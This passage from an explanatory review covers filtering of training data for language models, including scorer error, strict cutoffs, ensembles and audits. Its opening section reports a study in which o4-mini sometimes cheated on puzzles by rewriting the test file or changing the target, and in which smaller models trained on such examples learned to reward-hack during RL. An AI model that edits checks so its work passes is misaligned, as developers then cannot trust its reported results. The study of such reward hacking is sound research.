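A filter can also pass examples that are plainly bad. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a small number of them affect a model trained on them. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file that tests it. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle to an easier one, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the solution solves the original puzzle.

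The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these (roughly 190), o4-mini had cheated without being asked to, usually after failing to find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the kept attempts and then ran RL with the proxy reward on 4,000 new puzzles.

Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RL. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six. These models still almost never cheated when RL began, so a test at that point would have found little wrong, but cheating spread in several of them within 100 steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended up cheating in 96% of its answers and became worse at solving the puzzles without cheating. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B cheated in fewer than 20% of theirs, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

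The bad examples also affected how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter version that had learned to cheat through RL alone left the test intact and changed the target number to one it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues tested how much contamination matters by building sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Cheating appeared sooner with more contamination. In a small Qwen2.5 model, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with 5% contamination and at 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% at all three levels.

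The researchers conclude that the share of bad examples matters, but in this test the number of bad examples rose along with the share. Comparing this test with the main experiment helps separate the two effects. For Llama 3.2 3B, 100 bad examples in a set of 2,000 led to far more cheating than about 190 in the main experiment's set of 15,599. This supports their conclusion, although the larger set also gave the model much more practice at solving puzzles honestly.

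The cheating spread to other tasks, in a form the models had never practised on the puzzles. The researchers tested three models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and showed them only some of the tests. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, they used an AI judge to identify code that merely returned the expected values. For a Qwen2.5 model specialised in coding, the share of such solutions rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after RL. For Qwen3 8B, it was only 3% after fine-tuning but 17% after RL.

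The filter did little to concentrate the bad examples in this case because it kept about 97% of the attempts. A strict preference filter could concentrate them much more. If a scorer overrates examples with a flaw that appears in 0.12% of a pool, keeping only the top 10% can raise their share to 1.2%, the level that was enough here.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, even with the same RL and the same flawed reward. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy tested. RL had strengthened cheating that this model apparently wouldn't have learned without those examples. But removing the examples relied on the true reward, which is easy to compute for arithmetic and usually unavailable to a developer using a preference scorer.

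*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with 10% of the demonstrations contaminated. RL on the proxy reward alone soon led to cheating. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, kept cheating minimal and brought accuracy close to that of RL on the true reward. The second reward could discourage cheating because most of the demonstrations were honest, and the paper doesn't claim it always would.

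## What happens when pretraining text is filtered more strictly?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, mostly from web pages that developers have usually filtered. Most experiments on strict pretraining filters use quality classifiers trained on a trusted set of documents, and only a few use preference scorers.

Much of this evidence applies to preference scorers, because a strict top-k filter concentrates errors and discards most of the pool however the scores are produced. But the two kinds of scorer make different errors, so the cutoff at which filtering becomes harmful with one doesn't reliably predict the cutoff for the other.

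Strict filtering can make a model worse in three ways:

- Selected scorer error: the kept pages are worse than their scores suggest.
- Lost variety: the kept pages are good, but they cover fewer subjects and styles.
- Too little data: so few pages remain that the model trains on less text or sees the same pages many times.

An experiment can rule out the third cause by giving every model the same amount of fresh text. The first two are harder to separate, because a scorer that underrates a whole subject both makes an error and reduces the variety of the text.

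### An early warning

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested the common belief that stricter filtering always gives better training data. Gao filtered the text with a classifier trained to distinguish OpenWebText2, a curated web collection, from Common Crawl, a public archive of raw web pages.

The filter used the same soft cutoff as OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, which keeps a document if a random number drawn for it exceeds 1 minus its score. With the usual form of this draw, a document with score s passes with probability (2 − s)^(−α), where a larger α makes the filter stricter. A document that scores 1 always passes, while one that scores 0 passes half the time at α = 1 and once in 256 times at α = 8. Gao's six settings kept 59%, 36%, 24%, 17%, 12% and 7% of the documents, compared with about 1.3% for OpenAI's filter.

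For each setting, Gao collected 40 GB of filtered text and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed this pattern. The strictest filter almost never produced the best model, and the best setting varied from task to task.

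Gao suspected that the cause was Goodhart's law in its regressional form, but a follow-up test supports loss of variety at least as strongly. Gao trained a second classifier to measure how closely each training set resembled books. A filter that favoured good writing in general should have raised the share of book-like text, since junk pages don't resemble books. Instead, the share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, also fell, but only once the filter was discarding about another 20 percentage points of documents.

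Every model was trained on 40 GB of text, so too little data can't explain the fall. The experiment can't separate the other two causes, because the classifier seems to have erred mainly by underrating text unlike its trusted set.

### What a quality classifier ranks highest

A classifier may seem to pick the pages most like its trusted set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple first released in 2025, explain why it doesn't. Suppose the classifier learns from equal numbers of trusted and web documents and is as accurate as possible. Its score for a document x is then

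p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)),

where each p is the probability of drawing x from that source. Dividing top and bottom by p_web(x) shows that the score depends only on the ratio p_trusted(x) / p_web(x). The classifier therefore gives its highest scores to text that is much more common in the trusted set than on the web, even if that text is rare in both.

An invented example shows the effect of a tighter cutoff:

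| Kind of text | Share of trusted set | Share of web pool | Ratio | Share of top 33.1% | Share of top 3.1% | Share of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 60% | 30% | 2 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Explanations | 30% | 3% | 10 | 9% | 97% | 0% |
| Exam questions | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.3% | 3% | 100% |
| Other pages | 0% | 66.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loosest cutoff removes the unwanted pages and makes the pool more like the trusted set. The next cutoff removes all the articles, even though most of the trusted set is articles, and the strictest leaves only exam questions.

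Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in models with 350 million parameters. They filtered a pool of 32 trillion tokens of web text with each of five trusted sets, varying the fraction of text they kept. With four of the sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest cutoffs, probably because the selected text was too specialised.

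They also measured each model's loss on the trusted set itself, or how badly it predicted that text. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

To find out why, the researchers split one trusted set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top-scoring tenth and made predictions of the bottom tenth much worse. The top tenth was also the most similar to ARC-Easy, so accuracy on that benchmark could rise without some of the lost variety, even as the loss on the whole set got worse.

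The filtered text could even be better for training than the trusted text used to select it. The researchers used a small trusted set to select the top 20% of the pool, then built a classifier using this much larger selection as a new trusted set. A model trained on the top 1% of the pool, as ranked by that classifier, reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new trusted set.

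These experiments always had enough fresh text to avoid repetition, so a shortage of data can't explain the U shape. They also revealed that one classifier had learned to give short documents higher scores because its trusted set contained unusually short ones. Choosing web documents of matching length removed this bias, but changing which trusted documents the classifier learned from did not.

Another test supports the idea that strict filtering removes variety. Models trained on middle-scoring text predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than a model trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle-scoring text may be more diverse. They conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and advise against using it to find a tiny "golden" set.

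### Higher scores for a Wikipedia style

A scorer can also rate a page higher because of how it presents information. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three widely used classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. These classifiers learned from an AI model's grades instead of a trusted set, so they resemble preference scorers more closely than the classifiers in the two previous studies do.

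The researchers took 100,000 web pages and asked a language model to rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At a cutoff of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed, even though the originals had scored 2 or lower. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested with one of the classifiers.

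Some of this increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a messy page easier to learn from. But human ratings suggest that the AI grades were already too generous. Three students rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as the AI grader, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

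This is direct evidence that the scorer makes errors and that someone who knows the filter could get unwanted pages past it. The researchers trained no language models, so the study can't show how much harm the extra pages would do or rule out any cause of a trained model's decline.

### Filters trained on preferences

In *QuRating*, the closest test of a strict preference filter, Wettig and colleagues compared top-k selection with the softer sampling described earlier (τ = 2). Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained for one pass on 30 billion tokens, about 11.5% of the pool. They did not change the mix of broad sources, such as books, code and Wikipedia.

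The table gives average accuracy over ten tasks, along with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary held-out text (lower is better).

| Quality scored | Accuracy, top-k | Accuracy, softer sampling | Perplexity, top-k | Perplexity, softer sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4% | 45.0% | 10.53 | 8.90 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8% | 46.2% | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Educational value | 46.7% | 46.7% | 10.59 | 8.91 |
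| Required expertise | 43.9% | 46.0% | 11.54 | 8.93 |

Random selection gave 44.9% accuracy and a perplexity of 8.96. Selecting the most educational pages was almost as good as training on 50% more random text, which gave 46.8% accuracy, but selecting the most polished writing was worse than selecting at random. Which quality the filter selected for therefore mattered at least as much as how strict it was. Even when top-k selection raised the average, it always did worse than random selection on at least one task.

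A shortage of data can't explain the high perplexity under top-k selection, because the models trained on equal amounts of fresh text. Wettig and colleagues attribute it to poor coverage of the full range of text. Softer sampling restores variety, but it also selects less strongly for the scorer's errors, so its success could come from either effect. They did find such errors, including pages about schools and universities that scored high for educational value but taught the reader nothing.

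They also measured how filtering changed the variety of web pages where people and organisations describe themselves. When softer sampling by educational value kept 10% of the pages, it kept 16% of those about research and universities but only 6% of those about women's fashion. Top-k selection made such differences much larger.

*CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a newer preference filter, also uses softer sampling. The researchers began with about 30 human comparisons each for code, maths and logic. AI agents worked out written criteria from these comparisons and used the criteria to judge 25,000 more pairs in each area. The researchers then trained a Bradley-Terry scorer on the AI judgements.

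The scorer agreed with people on about 90% of test pairs in each area, though the test included only pairs on which all three annotators had agreed. Llama 3.1 models trained further on the selected text did better than those trained further on randomly chosen text. This supports filtering by preference, but a comparison with random text can't show whether a strict cutoff would have done better or worse.

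*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used three scorers: a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a program that checks Python code against a style guide. Despite the paper's title, none of them was trained on preference comparisons. The language models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. When filtering left too little text, it was repeated to reach the same total.

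Filtering greatly reduced unwanted content in the models' output. But in the experiments on personal information and code style, it also reduced general ability the most, which the researchers measured by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger model.

Another method kept all the text and marked each sentence or line as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds and then generated text marked as good. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 while largely preserving general ability. Both methods used the same scorers, so the loss of ability from filtering probably came mostly from the discarded text rather than from scorer errors. Korbak and colleagues repeated the filtered text, so their results don't show whether the loss came from reduced variety or from too little data.

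### When unfiltered text wins

With enough computing power, even text that most developers would discard can be useful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They looked for the best result possible with each dataset, however many passes over the data it took.

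On the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with five filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| No heavy repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these rules with others | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on text from any of the first four filters, however long training continued. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered pool than with any of the five filters. The researchers measured loss on three collections of cleaner text, so the unfiltered pool's advantage didn't come merely from its resemblance to the test text. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar.

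Only one of the filters used a quality classifier, and it left about 14 million tokens, very little for a model with a billion parameters. When the researchers increased this set to 100 million tokens, the unfiltered pool and the looser filters still gave better results. But 100 million tokens is less than a sixth of the full pool, so the strictest filter may have done worse because it left too little data.

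The results rule out the idea that junk text must do lasting harm to a large model. The researchers added documents with their words in random order to the pool. This raised the loss for a small model. For a model with 330 million parameters, it eventually lowered the loss in all but the most extreme case, where there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together. Strings of random letters were mostly unhelpful, but they did less harm as models grew.

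False text that looks trustworthy is more dangerous. Mohri and colleagues analyse a simplified model that answers a question from similar training documents. Let P be the share of those documents with the right answer, a the share of wrong documents that a filter keeps, and b the share of right documents that it keeps. Filtering reduces the loss by

−log(P + (1 − P) × a/b).

This is positive only if a is smaller than b. If 95% of the relevant documents are right, a perfect filter reduces the loss by about 0.05 nats, while a filter that keeps wrong documents three times as often as right ones increases it by about 0.10 nats. Scorer errors near the top of the ranking could therefore make a strict filter harmful even if a looser filter using the same scorer helped.

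To estimate how common false text is, the researchers had an AI model check web documents related to exam questions in four subjects. In each subject, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. The check was small, but it suggests that even a perfect filter may gain little on such questions.

Unfiltered text took more passes to overtake RefinedWeb when the pool of text was larger. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these trends, the researchers predict that unfiltered text from the whole web, a pool of 240 trillion tokens, would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. They estimate that the largest recent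 training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 2,000 times fewer.

Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. One version of the prediction uses a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, at which 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 40 passes through the pool. The other version allows four passes, which implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both versions extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments. They also compare the full pool only with RefinedWeb, so they can't be used to estimate when the full pool would overtake text selected by a quality classifier or a preference scorer.

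### Repeating good documents

Developers can train longer on a strictly filtered set by repeating it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb. DCLM-Baseline contains the 10% of RefinedWeb documents that a quality classifier scored highest, so both models saw the same number of tokens. The repeated set gave better results at several scales, as long as the researchers increased weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small and discourages memorisation.

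They also measured how much repetition alone hurts performance. Every model in this test had 12.6 billion parameters and was trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, but some were trained on fewer unique tokens, repeated more times. The scores are normalised averages over 22 tasks.

| Passes through the data | Usual weight decay | Best weight decay tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
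| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

This is the clearest evidence that too little data can cause decline, because the filter and the length of training stayed the same. The smaller sets may also have been somewhat less varied, but they were random samples, so the classifier's errors were no more common in them. With the usual weight decay, ten passes over the data worsened the result by 0.061 points, and better settings removed more than half of that decline.

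These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, because Fang's team trained on the looser set for only one pass, whereas Mohri's team repeated every set until further passes stopped helping or they ran out of computing power. Fang and colleagues expected that if data became much scarcer than computing power, a few passes through RefinedWeb would beat many through DCLM-Baseline.

The number of times a document is repeated can depend on its rank. When there was plenty of text, using each top-ranked document once worked best. In a test with less text, the researchers used up to five copies of the best documents and fewer copies of lower-ranked ones. This scored 41.2 out of 100 on the 22 tasks, compared with 40.4 when every chosen document had five copies. The difference is small, but the method avoids an all-or-nothing cutoff, much like the softer sampling in *QuRating*.

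### How the best retention fraction depends on compute

If a filter keeps a fraction q of a pool of P tokens, training on D tokens takes about D / (q × P) passes through the kept text. A larger computing budget usually means a larger D, but the amount of web text doesn't grow to match. For example, the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or just over five passes. If the filter had kept five times as much text, about one pass would be enough.

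Filtering still helps when fresh text is plentiful. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models of several sizes did significantly better on eight tasks when trained on 172 billion filtered tokens than on the same number of randomly sampled ones. Because this comparison used a single token budget, it can't show whether the best cutoff changes with scale.

Direct evidence conflicts on whether larger models need looser filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which typically kept the 10% of tokens from documents most similar to benchmark questions, concluded that they do. Nait Saada and colleagues varied model size and training length but found no clear trend in the best fraction of data to keep once they allowed for noise. They think the other result probably differs because it relies on extrapolation. However, their own experiments never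 repeated any text, and avoiding repetition is the main reason to loosen a filter as computing budgets grow.

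## How can a developer choose the cutoff and limit scorer error?

The best retention fraction depends on the pool, the scorer and the computing budget, so a developer can't simply copy a cutoff that worked elsewhere. With about a thousand labels, a developer can measure how well the scorer works at each score level before training anything. Other remedies combine several scorers or make selection less strict. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on best-of-n and RL, but few on filtering.

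### Auditing the pool in bands

A developer can estimate how true quality changes with score by sampling:

1. Rank the pool by score and divide it into bands, with narrower bands near the top.
2. Draw a random sample from each band.
3. Mix the samples and ask independent judges to rate them without seeing the scores.
4. Plot the average rating of each band against its score.
5. Set the cutoff before the curve flattens or turns down.

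The bands should rank answers the same way the filter does. If the filter compares only answers to the same prompt, the bands should use each answer's rank within its prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In that audit, a judge's agreement with the labels over the whole set badly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among four answers to one prompt.

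Suppose a developer divides a pool of 100,000 examples into six bands and has judges mark 200 examples from each as good or bad. The results below are invented.

| Score band (percentile) | Examples in band | Judged good | 95% margin | Good examples if the cutoff is at the bottom of this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 50,000 | 31% | ±6.4 | 43.9% |
| 50–80 | 30,000 | 48% | ±6.9 | 56.8% |
| 80–90 | 10,000 | 65% | ±6.6 | 70.0% |
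| 90–95 | 5,000 | 75% | ±6.0 | 74.9% |
| 95–99 | 4,000 | 78% | ±5.7 | 74.8% |
| 99–100 | 1,000 | 62% | ±6.7 | 62.0% |

The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the share judged good. The last column is an average weighted by band size, so for the top 10% it is (5 × 75 + 4 × 78 + 1 × 62)/10 = 74.9%.

A stricter cutoff raises the average only if the examples it removes are worse than the ones that remain. Here, moving the cutoff from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the data without raising the average, so the 90th is the better choice. A developer who needs more text could lower the cutoff to the 80th percentile and accept 70%.

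With 200 labels per band, the developer can trust large differences but not small ones. The 16-point fall at the top has a margin of error of 8.8 points, so it is almost certainly real. The 3-point rise just before it has a margin of 8.3 points, so the curve may already be flat there. Narrowing that margin to 3 points would take about 1,500 labels per band.

Rare flaws are harder to find. If none of the 200 examples from a band has a particular serious flaw, up to 1.5% of the band could still have it. In the arithmetic puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues used, a training set with about 1.2% cheating examples was enough to make cheating spread in some models during RL.

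The bad examples in the top band are worth reading closely, because they may share a flaw that the developer can remove directly. Dropping the whole band would raise the share of good examples only from 74.9% to 76.3%.

The evidence for such audits comes from best-of-n sampling, where Gui and colleagues found that directly measuring quality at the top of the ranking predicted well where a limit on n would help. No one has yet tested whether choosing a cutoff this way leads to a better trained model. The ratings also don't measure how much variety the filter removes, so a developer should still train small models on the data kept at two or three promising cutoffs.

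### Why the judge must be independent

An audit can find only the scorer errors that the judge doesn't share. Suppose a quarter of the top band consists of fluent answers with invented sources, which the scorer learned from its training comparisons to score highly. A judge who checks the sources rejects these answers and accepts 62% of the band. A judge model trained on the same comparisons might accept them all, which would raise the band's acceptance rate to 87%. The curve would then rise all the way to the top band, and the developer would choose the worst of the strict cutoffs.

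In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) saw a milder version of this when they ran RL with small reward models. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a PaLM 2 model not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimization, with win rates that fell as the KL divergence grew.

The pretrained model behind a scorer also affects its scores. All the small reward models learned from the same comparisons, but those built on the same pretrained model as the selecting scorer gave its choices higher scores than those built on a different one did. A separate AI judge may therefore still share some of the scorer's biases. A developer can afford to have people provide a thousand labels, and for code or maths a program can check the answers.

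Random mistakes by the judge do less harm. If judges mislabel 10% of examples regardless of quality, a true difference of 20 points between two bands appears as 16, and the curve keeps its shape. Random mistakes are more misleading when a developer compares several scorers with one judge. Each scorer's measured error is its score minus the judge's rating, so the judge's noise appears in every measurement as if it were an error the scorers shared. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with unrelated mistakes solves this problem, because the covariance between errors measured against one judge and errors measured against the other contains no judge noise. They recommend judges of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a held-out model.

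The same labels can help a developer choose a scorer. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the gain in true quality from ideal RL equals the covariance, over the starting model's answers, between true quality and the density ratio. They propose using this covariance to compare reward models without training a language model on each. For a filter, the covariance is the average quality of the kept examples minus that of the pool. A developer can estimate this difference for another scorer from the 1,200 labels above by weighting each label by the number of examples it represents, from 250 in the lowest band to 5 in the highest.

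### Combining several scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, an example that fools one may not fool the rest. A group of scorers used together is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R1 to Rk:

- Mean: (R1 + … + Rk)/k.
- Worst-case: the lowest of the k scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the mean minus w times the variance of the k scores, where w sets the penalty for disagreement.

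Suppose three scorers all give answer A a 5 and give answer B a 9, a 6 and a 3. B has the higher mean, 6 to 5, but A has the higher worst-case score, 5 to 3. The variance of B's scores is 6, so with w = 0.5, A also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score, 5 to 3.

Coste and colleagues trained five scorers, each with 44 million parameters, on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold scorer, labelled the comparisons. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They used the five scorers as an ensemble for best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, and for 3,000 steps of PPO.

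| | Gain in gold score, best-of-12,500 | Win rate, best-of-12,500 | Win rate, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label noise | up to about 30% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| 25% label noise | up to about 75% | 58.2% | 63.0% |

(The gains are for ensembles compared with the average single scorer. The win rates are for the uncertainty-weighted score against single scorers, with a small KL penalty in PPO.)

The win rates are easier to interpret than the gains, because a percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the score's zero lies. With best-of-n, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no overoptimization, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, those two scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no noticeable loss in performance. A single scorer needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which significantly lowered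 the final gold score.

Four scorers did about as well as five and clearly better than three. A single scorer's loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict whether it would be overoptimized, which is another reason to audit the top of the ranking directly.

### When the scorers share a mistake

The scorers in that experiment differed only in their random seeds, so they may have had many errors in common. Suppose J scorers each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean score's error is then

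σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five scorers cuts the error variance to a fifth if their errors are independent. If ρ = 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 60%, and adding more scorers could never cut it below half. In the earlier example, where quality and error have equal variance, the top 10% has an average quality of 1.24 with one scorer. Averaging five scorers would raise this to 1.60 with independent errors, but only to 1.39 with ρ = 0.5. Averaging a hundred scorers with ρ = 0.5 would raise it only to 1.43.

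Combining scorers also doesn't help when they all reward the same systematic flaw. In the defect example, a flaw present in 1% of the pool appears in 63% of the top 1%. If only one of five otherwise perfect scorers rewards the flaw, that share falls to about 4% with the mean score and to 1% with the worst-case score. If all five reward it, the share stays at 63% however the developer combines their scores.

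Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much it helps to build an ensemble from reward models with different pretraining runs. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. At a given size, the 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, ensembles of five from different pretraining runs won 90% of comparisons with the original model. Ensembles from one pretraining run won 87.3%, and single reward models won 85.3%.

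Even in diverse ensembles, the scorers shared some biases, which RL exploited. After RL, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became shorter and lost their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every scorer in the ensemble had rated these changes favorably. A filter with the same bias could not add lists to answers, but if 8% of the answers in a pool contained lists, keeping the top 10% of the pool could raise that share to as much as 80%.

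Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, in ideal RL, as an ensemble grows, the result of training on its mean score approaches the result of training on the scorers' underlying average score, including any bias in that average. Even when the scorers agree, their scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every scorer adds 2 points for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers were 2 points better.

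Disagreement may also be a weak signal on the ordinary text that a filter handles. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measured the disagreement between two reward models trained with different seeds. Its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 on a fine-tuned model's normal answers, compared with −0.70 on answers that another model had generated to provoke disagreement. A variance penalty could therefore help against the strange outputs of RL but mostly add noise to a filter.

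Prompt offsets also complicate taking the lowest of five scores, because the lowest score may simply come from the scorer with the lowest offset for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small training penalty on (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the average score for each prompt towards zero. This suits best-of-n, which compares responses to the same prompt, but in a pool-wide filter it could also erase real differences between prompts, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found useful for selection.

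### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, and a filter may have to score billions of documents. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one language model three output layers, each producing its own score, and used the lowest. PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter model reached similar gold scores with this method and with three separate reward models. The method needed much less memory, and one pass through the training data instead of three.

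Other designs give each scorer a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on top of a shared model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers did. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes using dropout to get an ensemble from one network, by running it several times with different random parts switched off. All these designs use a single pretrained model, so they lack the diversity between pretrained models that helped most in the T5 experiments.

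These ensemble experiments used best-of-n or RL, not filtering. The closest test of an ensemble as a filter is *FIRE* (2025), which combined four raters of text quality to select pretraining data. Its raters covered several dimensions of quality, so they varied more than copies of one scorer trained with different seeds.

### Softened selection

A developer can also keep the scorer and follow it less strictly. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues study, draws n answers and picks answer i with probability

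exp(λ·ri) / (exp(λ·r1) + … + exp(λ·rn)).

With λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and with a very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. If three answers have scores of 1, 2 and 3, their chances of being chosen are 9%, 24% and 67% with λ = 1, while λ = 3 gives the top answer a 95% chance.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a one-time sample of answers with both proxy scores and true quality, perhaps from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to use all the time. It works as follows:

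1. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u.
2. For a given λ, simulate soft best-of-n on many sets of n answers.
3. In each set, calculate the covariance between true quality and u, using the selection probabilities as weights, and average it over the sets.
4. Adjust λ until the average is zero.

The averaged covariance is the rate at which true quality changes as λ rises. Relying more on the scorer improves true quality while this covariance is positive. Once it is negative, the scorer ranks worse answers higher among those likely to win.

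Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuned soft best-of-n on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after reversing the scorer's ranking at the top. They measured how often the chosen summary was clearly better than a random one. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and used them to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n overoptimized, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ matched but did not exceed the highest quality that best-of-n had reached, and stayed near that level as n grew. With some scorers, selection reduced quality from the start, so the best setting was λ = 0, which chooses an answer at random.

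These tests covered only the choice of an answer at the time of use. Several things would change if a developer applied the method to a data filter:

- All the examples in the pool would compete, instead of n answers to one prompt, so prompt offsets would affect the result.
- The developer would have to choose both λ and the number of examples to keep.
- A banded audit could supply the true quality scores.
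- The tuning would maximise the average quality of the selected examples, but the developer wants the best trained model, which also needs enough data and variety.

The developer should also plot average quality over a wide range of λ. Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality has at most one turning point as best-of-n selects more strongly, but this can fail if the scorer's quality curve turns more than once. In the defect example, average quality falls and then recovers as the cutoff gets stricter. Quality also fell and then rose late with some of the scorers that Khalaf and colleagues trained.

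### What softening does to a filter

The softer sampling in *QuRating* applies the same idea to a real filter, with 1/τ in place of λ. Wettig and colleagues implemented it with the Gumbel top-k trick, which divides every score by τ, adds random noise, and keeps the k highest results. The softened filter is therefore equivalent to a top-k filter whose scorer has been made noisier on purpose.

Extra noise hurts when the scorer's only errors are random. With equal variances for quality and error, adding bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the average quality of the top 1% from 1.88 to 1.54. The same noise helps against the defect, reducing the defective share of the top 1% from 63% to 36%. If the defect lowers true quality by 3 points, the noise also raises average quality from −0.40 to 0.46. But loosening the cutoff to 10% without noise works better against the defect, giving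 a defective share of 9.5% and an average quality of 1.35. Adding noise is more useful when the developer must select a small set and wants it to stay varied.

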